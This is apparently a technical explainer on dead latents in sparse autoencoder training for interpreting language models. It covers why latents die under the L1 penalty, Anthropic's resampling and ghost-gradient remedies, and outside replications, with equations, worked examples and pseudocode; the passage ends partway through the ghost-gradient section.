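# Dead latents in sparse autoencoder training: resampling, ghost gradients and what replaced them

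## How a sparse autoencoder works and why its latents die

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts that a person can interpret. Each part corresponds to a hidden unit called a latent (many papers say "feature" or "neuron"), and only a few latents should be active on any given input. During training, some latents stop activating on any input. These dead latents take up space and computation but contribute nothing. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic began resetting dead latents at intervals, a procedure called resampling. In January 2024 it switched to an added loss called ghost gradients, and within months it had dropped both methods.

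Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons make poor units of explanation. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests and academic citations. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. Since most concepts are absent from most inputs, one can hope to recover these directions by finding a large set of them, called a dictionary, that can rebuild any activation from only a few at a time. Bricken and colleagues did this for a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Researchers have since applied the method to much larger models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy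 and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The SAE of Bricken and colleagues has one hidden layer. Let $x$ be an activation vector with $n$ entries, and let $m$ be the number of latents, usually several times larger than $n$. The SAE computes

$$\bar{x} = x - b_d$$

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e \bar{x} + b_e)$$

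$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The vector $b_d$ is a learned bias that starts at the geometric median of the data, a kind of average that outliers barely affect, so the encoder works on departures from a typical activation. Row $w_i$ of the encoder matrix $W_e$ is the encoder vector of latent $i$. The latent's pre-activation is $z_i = w_i \cdot \bar{x} + b_i$, where $b_i$ is its entry in the encoder bias $b_e$. The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the latent fires when $z_i$ is positive, and its activation $f_i$ then equals $z_i$.

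The decoder matrix $W_d$ has one column per latent. Column $d_i$, the decoder vector, has length one and gives the direction that latent $i$ adds to the output. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus the bias $b_d$.

Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \left( \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1 \right)$$

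over a set $X$ of activation vectors. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. (Bricken and colleagues average it over the $n$ entries of the vector, which only rescales $\lambda$.) The second is the L1 penalty. Activations are never negative, so $\|f\|_1$ is simply their sum, and the coefficient $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses, sets how heavily that sum counts. What one would really like to keep low is L0, the number of latents active on an input. But L0 is a count, and its slope is zero almost everywhere, so it gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The L1 penalty stands in for it.

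### Why a dead latent stays dead

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. Write $r = x - \hat{x}$ for the residual, the part of the input that the reconstruction misses. For a single input, the chain rule gives these gradients for the weights that belong to latent $i$:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \mathbf{1}[z_i > 0]\,(\lambda - 2\, r \cdot d_i)\,\bar{x}$$

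$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_i} = \mathbf{1}[z_i > 0]\,(\lambda - 2\, r \cdot d_i)$$

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2 f_i\, r$$

The factor $\mathbf{1}[z_i > 0]$ is the slope of the ReLU, which is one when the latent fires and zero when it doesn't.

Suppose that $z_i$ is negative on every input. The ReLU's slope is then always zero, so the encoder vector and its bias get no gradient. The activation $f_i$ is also always zero, so the decoder vector gets no gradient either. Even if the residual pointed exactly along $d_i$ on a million inputs, which would make the latent useful, the encoder's gradient would still be zero because it is multiplied by the ReLU's slope.

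There is one way out. The bias $b_d$ belongs to the whole SAE and keeps changing while other latents train, and a change in it shifts $\bar{x}$ and with it every pre-activation. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that latents do revive by this route, though on some models far too slowly to help. (On those models many latents are dead before training even begins.)

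Researchers can't check a latent against every possible input, so in practice they call it dead if it has not fired over a stated number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used a sample of ten million tokens, but other papers use different numbers.

### How latents get there

Training raises the activation of a firing latent when $\lambda - 2\, r \cdot d_i$ is negative and lowers it when that quantity is positive. The activation therefore grows only where the residual extends more than $\lambda/2$ along the latent's decoder vector. This condition is hard to meet early in training, because decoder vectors start out random, and in a space of several hundred dimensions a random direction has little overlap with any particular residual. The reconstruction term is then small and as likely to be positive as negative,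 so the main consistent effect comes from the L1 penalty, which always pushes the activation down. This push does not weaken as the activation shrinks, because the slope of the L1 term is $\lambda$ whether the activation is 5 or 0.005.

The L1 penalty also acts on latents that have already found a use. They don't die, but their activations settle somewhat below the values that would reconstruct the input best, which researchers call shrinkage. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) treat shrinkage and dead latents as the two characteristic failures of L1 training.

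A small example shows the process in an SAE with two latents, A and B, and activations with two entries. We set $b_d$ to zero, $\lambda$ to 0.6 and the learning rate to 0.05. The data consist of two inputs, $P = (2, 0)$ and $Q = (0, 1)$. Latent A has $(1, 0)$ as both its encoder and decoder vector and reconstructs $P$ perfectly, so we hold it fixed. Latent B has the decoder vector $(0, 1)$, which is the right direction for reconstructing $Q$. But its encoder vector starts at $(0.1, -0.2)$ with a bias of zero, so its pre-activation is 0.2 on $P$ and $-0.2$ on $Q$, and it fires on $P$ instead of $Q$.

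Suppose training now takes a step on $P$. Latent B adds 0.2 of its direction to the output, which becomes $(2, 0.2)$, so the residual is $(0, -0.2)$ and $\lambda - 2\, r \cdot d_B = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0$. One step of gradient descent moves B's encoder vector to $(0, -0.2)$ and its bias to $-0.05$. Its pre-activation is now $-0.05$ on $P$ and $-0.25$ on $Q$, so latent B is dead. On $Q$, neither latent fires, so the output is the zero vector and the loss is 1. The loss would be 0.51 with B active at 0.7, but B gets no gradient that would reactivate it.

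Without the penalty, the same step on $P$ would have lowered B's pre-activation from 0.2 to 0.1, the next step to 0.05, and so on, halving each time and never reaching zero. The error term weakens as the error shrinks, so at this learning rate it takes the constant push of the L1 term to carry the pre-activation past zero. (With a learning rate of 0.1 or more, the error term alone would overshoot.) Whether the latent dies also depends on luck. If one starting weight had had the opposite sign, making B's encoder vector $(0.1, 0.2)$, the step on $P$ would have left B with a pre-activation of 0.15 on $Q$. A step on $Q$ would then have raised that to 0.26, and the latent would have been on its way to becoming useful.

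Real training averages the gradient over a batch (8,192 activation vectors for Bricken and colleagues), so pushes like those from $P$ and $Q$ usually arrive together and partly cancel. Bricken and colleagues saw more dead latents when the learning rate was too high, the batches were too small, training ran for too many steps, or the data was redundant, with many tokens from the same text or repeated passes over the same dataset. The choice of optimizer also mattered. They report this from experience, without controlled comparisons, but most of it is what the gradients above would suggest. A high learning rate causes bigger jumps across zero, and a small or repetitive batch is more likely to lack the rare input that would have pulled a latent up. Longer training gives latents more chances to die, and dead latents seldom recover.

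Neel Nanda (2023) reports in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* that the first few attempts at training an SAE failed because the L1 penalty coefficient was too high, which left almost every latent dead.

Later SAEs use other rules to decide which latents fire. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0 directly, so the loss needs no L1 term. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, use JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent and sets pre-activations below it to zero, leaving those above it unchanged. They penalize L0 itself and train the thresholds with an approximate gradient.

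Latents die under these rules too. Simon and colleagues point out that TopK adds another way for this to happen, because a latent can have a positive pre-activation on many inputs and still never rank among the top $k$. Chaudhry and colleagues built synthetic data from 1,024 strongly correlated directions in a 256-dimensional space. When they trained TopK SAEs on it without any method for reviving latents, over 95% of the latents died at typical sparsity levels. Those SAEs had no L1 penalty, so the penalty is only one of several causes of dead latents. In every case, a latent that doesn't fire gets no gradient.

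### What dead latents cost

The first problem with dead latents is that they waste computation, because every latent takes part in the matrix multiplications at every training step, dead or not. Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton made this point in the January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. They added that the share of dead latents grows with the size of the SAE and can easily pass 50% in very large ones, even with resampling.

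A few months later, Templeton and colleagues measured this in three SAEs they trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The live counts below are calculated from their figures.

| Latents in the SAE | Share dead | Latents still alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

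The largest SAE has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. Nearly 22 million of its latents were dead at the end of training.

The share of latents that die doesn't depend on width alone, though. *Aligned Training* (2026) gives a dead share of about 20% for standard ReLU SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, ten times the share in Anthropic's SAE with a million. The training recipes and underlying models differ, so a dead share from one setup is a poor guide to another. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no countermeasures, along with substantially worse reconstruction.

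Dead latents also reduce the number of concepts the dictionary can hold. An SAE is meant to have room for one concept per latent, so if 70% of a dictionary of 32,000 is dead, Simon and colleagues note, it can hold at most 9,600 concepts. The surviving latents then have to represent the missing concepts too, and a latent that represents several concepts brings back the superposition that the SAE was meant to undo.

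### Latents that are nearly dead

A count of dead latents understates the waste. Bricken and colleagues also tracked feature density, their term for the fraction of tokens on which a latent has a nonzero activation. Densities in a trained SAE span several powers of ten, so they plotted a histogram of the logarithm. On a linear scale, nearly every latent would fall in a single bar next to zero. They used the plot to judge how many latents the SAE had recovered and how rare the rarest of them were.

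Many of these histograms have two humps. In one run, latents in the right-hand hump fire on about one token in 100,000, and those in the left-hand hump on about one in 10 million. Bricken and colleagues call the left-hand hump the ultralow density cluster. They inspected latents informally and found almost all of those in the right-hand hump interpretable, but almost none of those in the ultralow density cluster. In larger SAEs with a strong L1 penalty, the humps tend to overlap, but the team could still separate the two groups by also plotting each latent's bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors. They concluded that the cluster is an artifact of autoencoder training and doesn't reflect anything about the transformer.

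A count of dead latents can easily miss latents this rare. If the firings are independent, a latent with a density of $10^{-7}$ has about a 63% chance of firing at least once in ten million tokens, and it would then count as alive under the test that Templeton and colleagues used. Yet it gets almost no training, because at a constant density it would fire about 800 times in the 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used over a million training steps.

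They also noticed that longer training killed more of these latents, which suggests that the cluster consists of latents that are still dying. A commenter on Nanda's post argued that because a latent's weights change only when it fires, they change more slowly as it fires less often, so a latent that already fires very rarely can take an enormous number of steps to die. On this view, the density of $10^{-7}$ only reflects how far the latents had got when training stopped.

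Nanda's replication used another one-layer language model, with 2,048 neurons, and trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on 2 billion tokens. None of the latents were dead, but about 60% had a density below $10^{-4}$ and formed a clearly separate hump in the density histogram. In Anthropic's main SAE, 4% of latents were dead and 7% had ultralow density. Removing the whole low-density group from Nanda's SAE lowered the share of the model's performance that the SAE recovered only from 92% to 91%.

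At regular intervals, Nanda reset every latent with a density below $10^{-5}$, which would have removed dead latents along with rare ones. The reset simply re-initialized the weights, unlike Anthropic's more complex procedure, and Nanda suggests this may account for the discrepancy. By the end of training, most latents in the cluster had densities just below $10^{-4}$, hundreds of times higher than Anthropic's hump at $10^{-7}$. The two clusters may have the same cause, but it isn't clear that they are the same phenomenon.

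In Nanda's cluster, 97.5% of the latents had encoder vectors pointing in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the cluster's average (1 would mean exactly the same direction). On one input, 95% of the cluster fired together. The decoder vectors did not share a direction. A second SAE, trained from a different random seed, learned almost the same encoder direction, with a similarity of 0.96 between the two averages. Nanda could not work out what the direction represented. Keeping the encoder at right angles to it throughout training produced a new cluster around a different direction.

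Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan offered an explanation in the February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Some transformer neurons are only weakly active across the whole dataset. If neuron $j$ is one of these and its activation is always close to zero, then after the SAE subtracts $b_d$, the encoder's input from that neuron is close to $-b_{d,j}$ on every token. Because this input is nearly constant, a latent's encoder weight on neuron $j$ acts as an extra bias. If the weight and the input have opposite signs, this bias is negative and the latent fires less.

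If a latent never develops a useful decoder direction, the gradient lowers its activation whenever it fires. It does this by reducing the latent's actual bias and by shifting the weights on the weakly active neurons so that the extra bias becomes more negative. According to the note, the weights on all other neurons meanwhile shrink towards zero, leaving an encoder vector made up almost entirely of weights on the weakly active neurons. The constant inputs are the same for every latent, so the encoder vectors of all the failed latents end up pointing the same way. A new random seed changes little, since the constants depend mostly on the data. The decoder vectors of latents that hardly fire also hardly train, which would explain why they looked random.

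Healthy latents, the three researchers add, put similar weights on the same neurons. They just have large weights elsewhere as well.

Anthropic's account fits most of what Nanda saw, and Anthropic says it confirmed some of the implications on larger models, though it asks readers to treat these notes like remarks at a lab meeting. However, Anthropic found the weight concentrated on a small number of neurons, while Nanda looked for such concentration and didn't find it. The commenter on Nanda's post had proposed a looser version that avoids this conflict. If the only remaining pressure on a latent is to fire as seldom as possible, its encoder vector should move towards whatever direction leaves nearly all the data on the negative side. Every failing latent would move towards the same direction, and if that direction is blocked, there may well be another, as Nanda's attempt to block it suggests.

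In both versions, the cluster is a by-product of ordinary latent death. Anthropic concluded in February 2024 that the L1 penalty kills latents before they learn a useful direction, and that the ultralow cluster consists of latents partway through this process. If that is right, the cluster needs no separate remedy, and anything that keeps latents alive long enough to become useful should also shrink it.

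## Resampling: resetting dead latents to fit badly reconstructed inputs

A dead latent gets no gradient, so gradient descent cannot change its weights to make it useful again. Four times during a training run, Bricken and colleagues looked for dead latents and overwrote each one's weights with new ones that pointed at an input the SAE was reconstructing badly.

### The procedure

The checks come at training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000. A latent counts as dead if it has not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, which at 8,192 activation vectors per step is about 102 million vectors. A latent with a density of $10^{-7}$, typical of the ultralow density cluster, would fire about ten times in that window, so it would almost never qualify for a reset. The window covers only half the time between checks, so a latent reset at step 25,000 has until step 37,500 to settle before its firings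 start to count. The run lasts a million steps, so latents that die after the last check, a tenth of the way through, stay dead.

At each check, Bricken and colleagues run the current SAE on a random subset of 819,200 inputs, or 100 batches' worth, and compute its loss on each one. They then give each input a probability proportional to the square of its loss:

$$p(x) = \frac{\mathcal{L}(x)^2}{\sum_{x'} \mathcal{L}(x')^2}$$

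Resampling draws one input from this distribution for each dead latent. This is meant to place new latents where the SAE performs worst, because a latent that starts there has an error to reduce from its first step, while one with random weights usually doesn't.

They don't explain why they square the loss, but squaring makes the worst-reconstructed inputs more likely to be chosen. Suppose the subset has just three inputs, with losses of 1, 2 and 3. The squares are 1, 4 and 9, so the inputs have probabilities of 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14. Without squaring, the probabilities would be 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Always choosing the worst input would reset every dead latent to fit the same input, which might be an outlier. With random draws, an input whose loss was 100 times that of every other input in the actual subset would be chosen for only about 1.2% of the dead latents.

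The code of an independent reproduction includes the L1 penalty in the loss used for resampling, which is the natural reading of Anthropic's description. But an input can then have a high loss just because it activates latents strongly, even if the SAE reconstructs it well. In the two-input example from the previous section, the SAE reconstructs $P$ perfectly and misses $Q$ altogether. The L1 penalty on $P$ is $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$, while the loss on $Q$ is 1, so the draw would pick $P$ 59% of the time. A smaller $\lambda$ would weaken this effect.

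Now let $x$ be the input drawn for dead latent $i$, and let $\nu$ be the average length of the live latents' encoder vectors. The latent's new weights are

$$d_i = \frac{x}{\|x\|_2}, \qquad w_i = 0.2\,\nu\,\frac{x}{\|x\|_2}, \qquad b_i = 0$$

The decoder vector has length one, like all the others, and points along the input. The encoder vector points the same way, so the latent responds to inputs like $x$ and adds the direction of $x$ to the output. Latent B in the earlier example died partly because it fired on $P$ while its decoder vector was right for $Q$.

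Bricken and colleagues call the small encoder vector and the zero bias crucial. They want the new latent to fire only weakly, even on inputs similar to $x$, because a strong contribution would disturb the live latents, which have adapted to working without it.

Finally, they reset the state that the optimizer, Adam, keeps for every weight they have changed. Adam scales each update using two running averages, one of the weight's recent gradients and one of their squares. The old averages describe a latent that no longer exists. (After 12,500 steps without a gradient they will have decayed to almost nothing anyway, at Adam's default settings, so this step is mostly a precaution.)

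### Building one new latent

Suppose the draw picks the third input, $x = (3, 4)$, which has a loss of 3. We set $b_d$ to zero and $\lambda$ to 0.1. The SAE currently outputs $(3, 2.4)$, so the residual is $(0, 1.6)$ and the squared error is 2.56. The L1 penalty on the active latents accounts for the other 0.44 of the loss.

The input has length 5, so the new decoder vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the live encoder vectors have an average length of 1, the new encoder vector has length 0.2 and is $(0.12, 0.16)$. The latent's pre-activation on $x$ is $0.12 \times 3 + 0.16 \times 4 = 1$, so it fires and the output moves to $(3.6, 3.2)$. The residual is now $(-0.6, 0.8)$, with a squared error of 1. The total loss has fallen from 3 to 1.54, which includes 0.1 for the new latent's L1 penalty. The quantity $\lambda - 2\, r \cdot d_i$ from the previous section is $0.1 - 0.56 = -0.46$, which is negative,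 so further training on this input will raise the activation.

With an encoder vector of length 1, the latent would have fired at 5 instead, moving the output to $(6, 6.4)$ and raising the squared error to 14.76, almost six times its value before the reset. Keeping the old bias could also have made the reset fail. If that bias had been $-1.2$, the pre-activation would have been $-0.2$, and the latent would not have fired on the input chosen to revive it.

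The example also shows a weakness of Anthropic's procedure, which copies the whole input, including the part that other latents already reconstruct. The SAE already had the first entry of $x$ right, and the new latent raised its reconstruction from 3 to 3.6. Pointing the new latent along the residual avoids this. With a decoder vector of $(0, 1)$ and an encoder vector of $(0, 0.2)$, the latent would fire at 0.8 and cut the squared error to 0.64.

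Some later versions do reset dead latents toward the residual. The algorithm in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) draws inputs uniformly, with no weighting by loss, and sets each dead latent's decoder vector to the normalized residual. It sets the encoder vector to 0.1 times the decoder vector, and the bias is again zero. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead takes the input with the largest residual in the current batch. In an ordinary SAE, this would make all the dead latents identical, but here each decoder vector can use only its own fixed subset of entries, so projecting the same vector onto different subsets gives different latents. Both SAEs use TopK rather than the L1 penalty that resampling was first paired with.

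### How well it works

Bricken and colleagues report that resampling lowered the total loss and increased the number of latents in the right-hand hump of the density histogram, where almost all latents are interpretable. It did better than both leaving dead latents alone and re-initializing them with the random scheme used at the start of training. They suggest this may be related to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that large networks train well because a few of their many random starting points are good by chance. On this view, each reset gives the SAE more chances to find a useful direction.

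They give no numbers for either comparison. They changed the training setup at different times, and the changes could interact, so they offered intuition and anecdotes rather than rigorous ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time).

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) directly compares resampling with standard training on a much larger model. Its SAEs had 131,072 latents and were trained on activations from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for 30,000 steps of 4,096 activation vectors each. Resampling after 5,000 steps gave a lower final loss. The paper's theory connects dead latents to spurious partial minima, which are points where adjusting the encoder alone or the decoder alone cannot lower the loss, although a better solution exists elsewhere. Resampling changes both at once, so it can move the SAE away from such a point. The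 lower loss is good evidence that resampling beats doing nothing, at least in a short run, but it doesn't establish that the revived latents are interpretable.

Measurements taken soon after a reset can also make a temporary benefit of resampling look lasting. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026) measures how closely separately trained SAEs match by averaging the similarity between each decoder vector and its nearest counterpart in another SAE. With resampling, this score rose to 0.888 at epoch 10 but then fell below that of SAEs trained without it.

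Bricken and colleagues report that the loss spikes at each resampling step and that training diverges if the resets come too often. The zero bias probably contributes to the spikes. A latent with zero bias fires, however weakly, on every input that points less than 90 degrees away from its encoder vector (after subtracting $b_d$), which can be a large share of the data. When thousands of these latents start firing at the same step, their contributions can add up to a large error. If the next reset arrives before the SAE has recovered from the last one, the errors presumably accumulate. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* turns resampling off when more than 80% of latents are dead, at which point a reset would replace most of the dictionary at once.

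### Conmy's experiments

Researchers outside Anthropic soon copied the procedure. The post *Some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning*, which announced a public library for training SAEs, calls it Anthropic's "wacky scheme" but follows it all the same. The most detailed early test came from Arthur Conmy (2023), in *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*. Conmy used the one-layer model from Nanda's replication and ranked five parts of the training recipe, from most to least important:

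1. the width of the SAE
2. resampling
3. lowering the learning rate and warming it up again, both at the start and after each resampling
4. the learning rate itself
5. shuffling the data, which may not matter at all

The ranking is based on L0 and loss recovered, which is the share of the model's performance that remains when the SAE's output replaces the real activations. Setting those activations to zero corresponds to 0%. Conmy resampled at steps 20,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000. In almost all runs, loss recovered rose sharply at these points. L0 also jumped, as expected with many latents at zero bias, but soon fell back to only slightly above its earlier value.

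These are before-and-after observations within a run. Conmy also directly compared a version of Anthropic's procedure with plain random re-initialization, on several SAEs with about 131,000 latents. Plain re-initialization gave slightly lower L0 but much lower loss recovered. This supports what Bricken and colleagues had reported without numbers. It also fits Nanda's suspicion that plain resets partly caused the large low-density cluster in the replication, although Conmy did not look at densities.

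The third trick, which isn't in Anthropic's paper, is to warm up the learning rate at the start of training and again immediately after each resampling. Each time, the rate starts at a tenth of its normal value and rises to the full value over 1,000 steps along a cosine curve. On the SAEs with 131,000 latents, this brought a reasonable gain in loss recovered, though it mattered less than the choice of resampling method. Conmy also tested it on SAEs about half as wide.

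Conmy doesn't explain why lowering the learning rate helps, but one reason may be the way Adam scales its updates. Adam's running averages start at zero, and it corrects for this early in training. The correction depends on the number of steps taken so far and is negligible by step 25,000. The reproduction mentioned above sets the averages of a reset latent to zero but leaves the step count alone, so the correction doesn't return. At Adam's default settings, the first update to each reset weight is then about three times the learning rate. If the gradient stays the same, the updates exceed six times the learning rate within ten steps, because the average of the gradients recovers faster than the average of their squares. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth more than offsets this increase. It also slows down the live latents while the reset ones are still adjusting.

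Conmy found that fewer latents died early in training at lower learning rates, but these runs seemed to end with a higher L0 and no better loss recovered. Conmy chose a final learning rate of 0.0012, slightly above Anthropic's 0.001. Conmy normally shuffled the data in a buffer of about 524,000 tokens, but the three SAEs trained without shuffling did better than the best shuffled ones. Conmy found this very surprising and did not recommend giving up shuffling.

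These results are provisional, because Conmy stopped many of the runs early and wrote the post quickly, about a month after the experiments. Most had trained on only about 245 million tokens, or 60,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, and so had passed two of the four resampling points. The runs behind the learning-rate result were even shorter. Conmy thought longer training would not change the conclusions much, because L0 and the loss recovered had generally leveled off.

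### The memory problem

Conmy slightly changed how inputs are selected, to save memory. The notes *reproducing results*, by the GitHub user shehper, show why this might be useful. This reproduction of Anthropic's paper used a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in the relevant layer, as in the original. The 800 million activation vectors stored for training took up about 770 GB. They are split into 20 files, so a machine with 64 GB of memory can handle ordinary training by working through the files in turn.

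Resampling needs a random subset of the whole dataset, however, and shehper's training machine could not load all of it. Shehper therefore borrowed a machine with more than a terabyte of memory, picked all four subsets of 819,200 vectors before training began, and saved them to a separate file. Each subset takes up only about 0.8 GB in 16-bit numbers, but drawing it requires access to the full dataset. The code in the full repository avoids loading everything at once by loading one file at a time and drawing an equal number of vectors from each. Evaluating 100 batches every 25,000 steps adds less than half a percent to training compute.

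shehper trained an SAE with 4,096 latents for about 500,000 steps, with four rounds of resampling. At the end, 93% of the latents were alive, and 5% of the live ones had ultralow density. Anthropic's main SAE, which has the same width, had 96% alive. shehper's loss curves spiked at the resampling steps, as Bricken and colleagues had described. The result confirms that someone outside Anthropic can follow the method and get an SAE whose latents are mostly alive. It doesn't show how much of that is due to the resets, because shehper didn't train an SAE without them.

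### Older forms of the same idea

Dictionary learning had a problem with unused atoms (dictionary entries) before SAEs existed. According to *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (2009), every dictionary learning technique sometimes produces atoms that are never or rarely used. The common practice was to replace them with randomly chosen training examples, which solved the problem in most cases.

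Irofti (2016), in *The Effect of Atom Replacement Strategies on Dictionary Learning*, measured how much the choice of replacement matters. The experiments used 2,048 image patches of 8 by 8 pixels, with at most eight atoms per patch. One of the algorithms was K-SVD, a standard method that alternates between choosing atoms for each patch and refitting the atoms one by one. Irofti found that once an atom went unused, the algorithm never used it again. The table gives K-SVD's reconstruction error after 50 iterations, averaged over ten runs. The last two columns differ only in when Irofti replaced the unused atoms. In the second-to-last column, they were replaced one at a time during each refitting stage, and in the last column, all together at the end of it.

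| Atoms | No replacement | Random vector | Worst-represented patch | Worst-represented patches, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.0294 | 0.0267 | 0.0191 | 0.0194 |
| 256 | 0.0291 | 0.0240 | 0.0168 | 0.0167 |
| 512 | 0.0257 | 0.0177 | 0.0123 | 0.0110 |

Pointing replacement atoms at badly represented data gives the lowest error at every size, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' report that their procedure beat both random re-initialization and no resampling in SAEs. Random replacement comes second, ahead of no replacement. With 512 atoms, the targeted methods cut the error by more than half. For one of the four algorithms, however, replacing atoms one at a time helped little and sometimes increased the error. K-SVD also has no trained encoder, so these results are relevant to where to point a new latent but don't cover encoder lengths, biases or Adam.

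*Dictionary learning* (2018) notes that choosing the single worst-reconstructed example is sensitive to outliers in the training data. It proposes training a small set of candidate atoms on the residuals and using those as replacements. Anthropic's weighted draw is a simpler compromise, since it favors badly reconstructed inputs without always picking the worst one.

A similar problem occurs in vector quantization, where a network replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. An entry that is never the nearest gets no gradient, for much the same reason as a dead latent. In *Jukebox* (2020), Dhariwal, Jun and colleagues trained a music generator with codebooks of 2,048 entries. Whenever an entry's average use fell below a threshold, they reset it to a randomly chosen encoder output from the current batch. This takes less computation than Anthropic's procedure because it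 needs no separate subset or loss calculation, but it ignores how well the network already handles the chosen vector. Such resets still improved the reconstruction of ImageNet pictures in both architectures tested in *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026).

For harder cases, *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* also mentions starting with a small sparsity penalty $\lambda$ and raising it gradually during training to keep atoms from falling out of use.

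## Ghost gradients: an extra loss that trains dead latents on the residual

Resampling gives a dead latent new weights all at once. In January 2024, Anthropic's Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton published a replacement called ghost gradients, or "ghost grads", which revives latents through gradient descent. At every training step, the method runs the dead latents on their own, using an activation function whose slope is never zero, and adds a loss that measures how badly their combined output predicts the residual. The dead latents still contribute nothing to the SAE's real output, but they now get a gradient.

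### The loss, step by step

A latent counts as dead once it has gone 2 million tokens without firing. For resampling the window was about 102 million, so ghost gradients start about 50 times sooner. This matters most for the ultralow density cluster. If firings are independent, a latent with a density of $10^{-7}$ has an 82% chance of staying silent for 2 million tokens, so most of the cluster gets ghost gradients at any given moment, whereas resampling would almost never have touched it. For a latent in the right-hand hump, with a density of $10^{-5}$, the chance of staying silent that long is about two in a billion. When a dead latent fires, its count resets to zero and it trains on the ordinary loss alone again.

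Let $D$ be the set of dead latents, and let $r = x - \hat{x}$ be the residual, as before. For each input, the method computes

$$u = \sum_{i \in D} e^{z_i} d_i$$

$$g = \gamma u, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\|r\|_2}{2\,\|u\|_2}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}} = c\,\|g - r\|_2^2, \qquad c = \frac{\|r\|_2^2}{\|g - r\|_2^2}$$

The vector $u$ is what the dead latents would output if each had the activation $e^{z_i}$ instead of zero. The factor $\gamma$ scales $u$ to half the length of the residual, which gives the ghost output $g$. The factor $c$ scales the ghost loss to equal the SAE's ordinary squared error, and training adds this scaled loss to the total loss. Both factors change from input to input, but the backward pass treats them as constants when computing gradients.

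In pseudocode for a single input, where `stop_grad` marks a quantity that the backward pass holds constant:

```
dead  = tokens_since_fired > 2_000_000
r     = stop_grad(x - x_hat)
z     = W_e[dead] @ (x - b_d) + b_e[dead]
u     = W_d[:, dead] @ exp(z)
gamma = stop_grad(norm(r) / (2 * norm(u)))
g     = gamma * u
error = sum((g - r)**2)
c     = stop_grad(sum(r**2) / error)
loss  = loss + c * error
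```

The method fails without the first two of these constants, $\gamma$ and $c$. With one dead latent, $g$ has half the length of the residual and points along the latent's decoder vector, whatever the pre-activation. If the backward pass differentiated through $\gamma$, the derivative of $g$ with respect to the pre-activation would be zero, and the encoder would get no gradient. With $\gamma$ held constant, the gradient is computed as if raising the pre-activation made $g$ longer.

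The same goes for $c$. Jermyn and Templeton say only that its numerator, the ordinary reconstruction loss, is treated as a constant. But if the denominator could vary, it would cancel the error that $c$ multiplies, and the ghost loss would have no gradient. Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, from April 2024, describes the whole factor as constant, which must be what Jermyn and Templeton meant.

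Jermyn and Templeton don't specify whether the target $r$ should also be held constant. If it isn't, the ghost loss also trains the live latents, pulling the reconstruction toward $x - g$ instead of $x$. Early on, $g$ points in a mostly arbitrary direction, so this would train the live latents to make errors that the dead ones happen to fit. SAELens, a public library for training SAEs, holds the target constant. Unlike the formulas above, its code computes $c$ separately for each entry of the vector, and it averages the ghost loss over the entries while summing the main loss. With 768 entries, as in GPT-2 small, the ghost loss is therefore about 1/768 of the main reconstruction loss.

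### Why an exponential

The exponential is always positive, so a ghost activation adds the latent's decoder direction to the output, as a real activation would. The exponential's slope is also always positive, so a gradient reaches the encoder however far below zero the pre-activation is.

A mistake in an early outside implementation shows why both properties matter. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), Joseph Bloom applied the exponential after the ReLU instead of in place of it. The ReLU turns every negative pre-activation into 0, and the exponential turns that 0 into 1. The ghost activation is therefore positive but constant, so its slope is zero. The ghost loss trains the dead latents' decoder vectors but leaves their encoder vectors unchanged.

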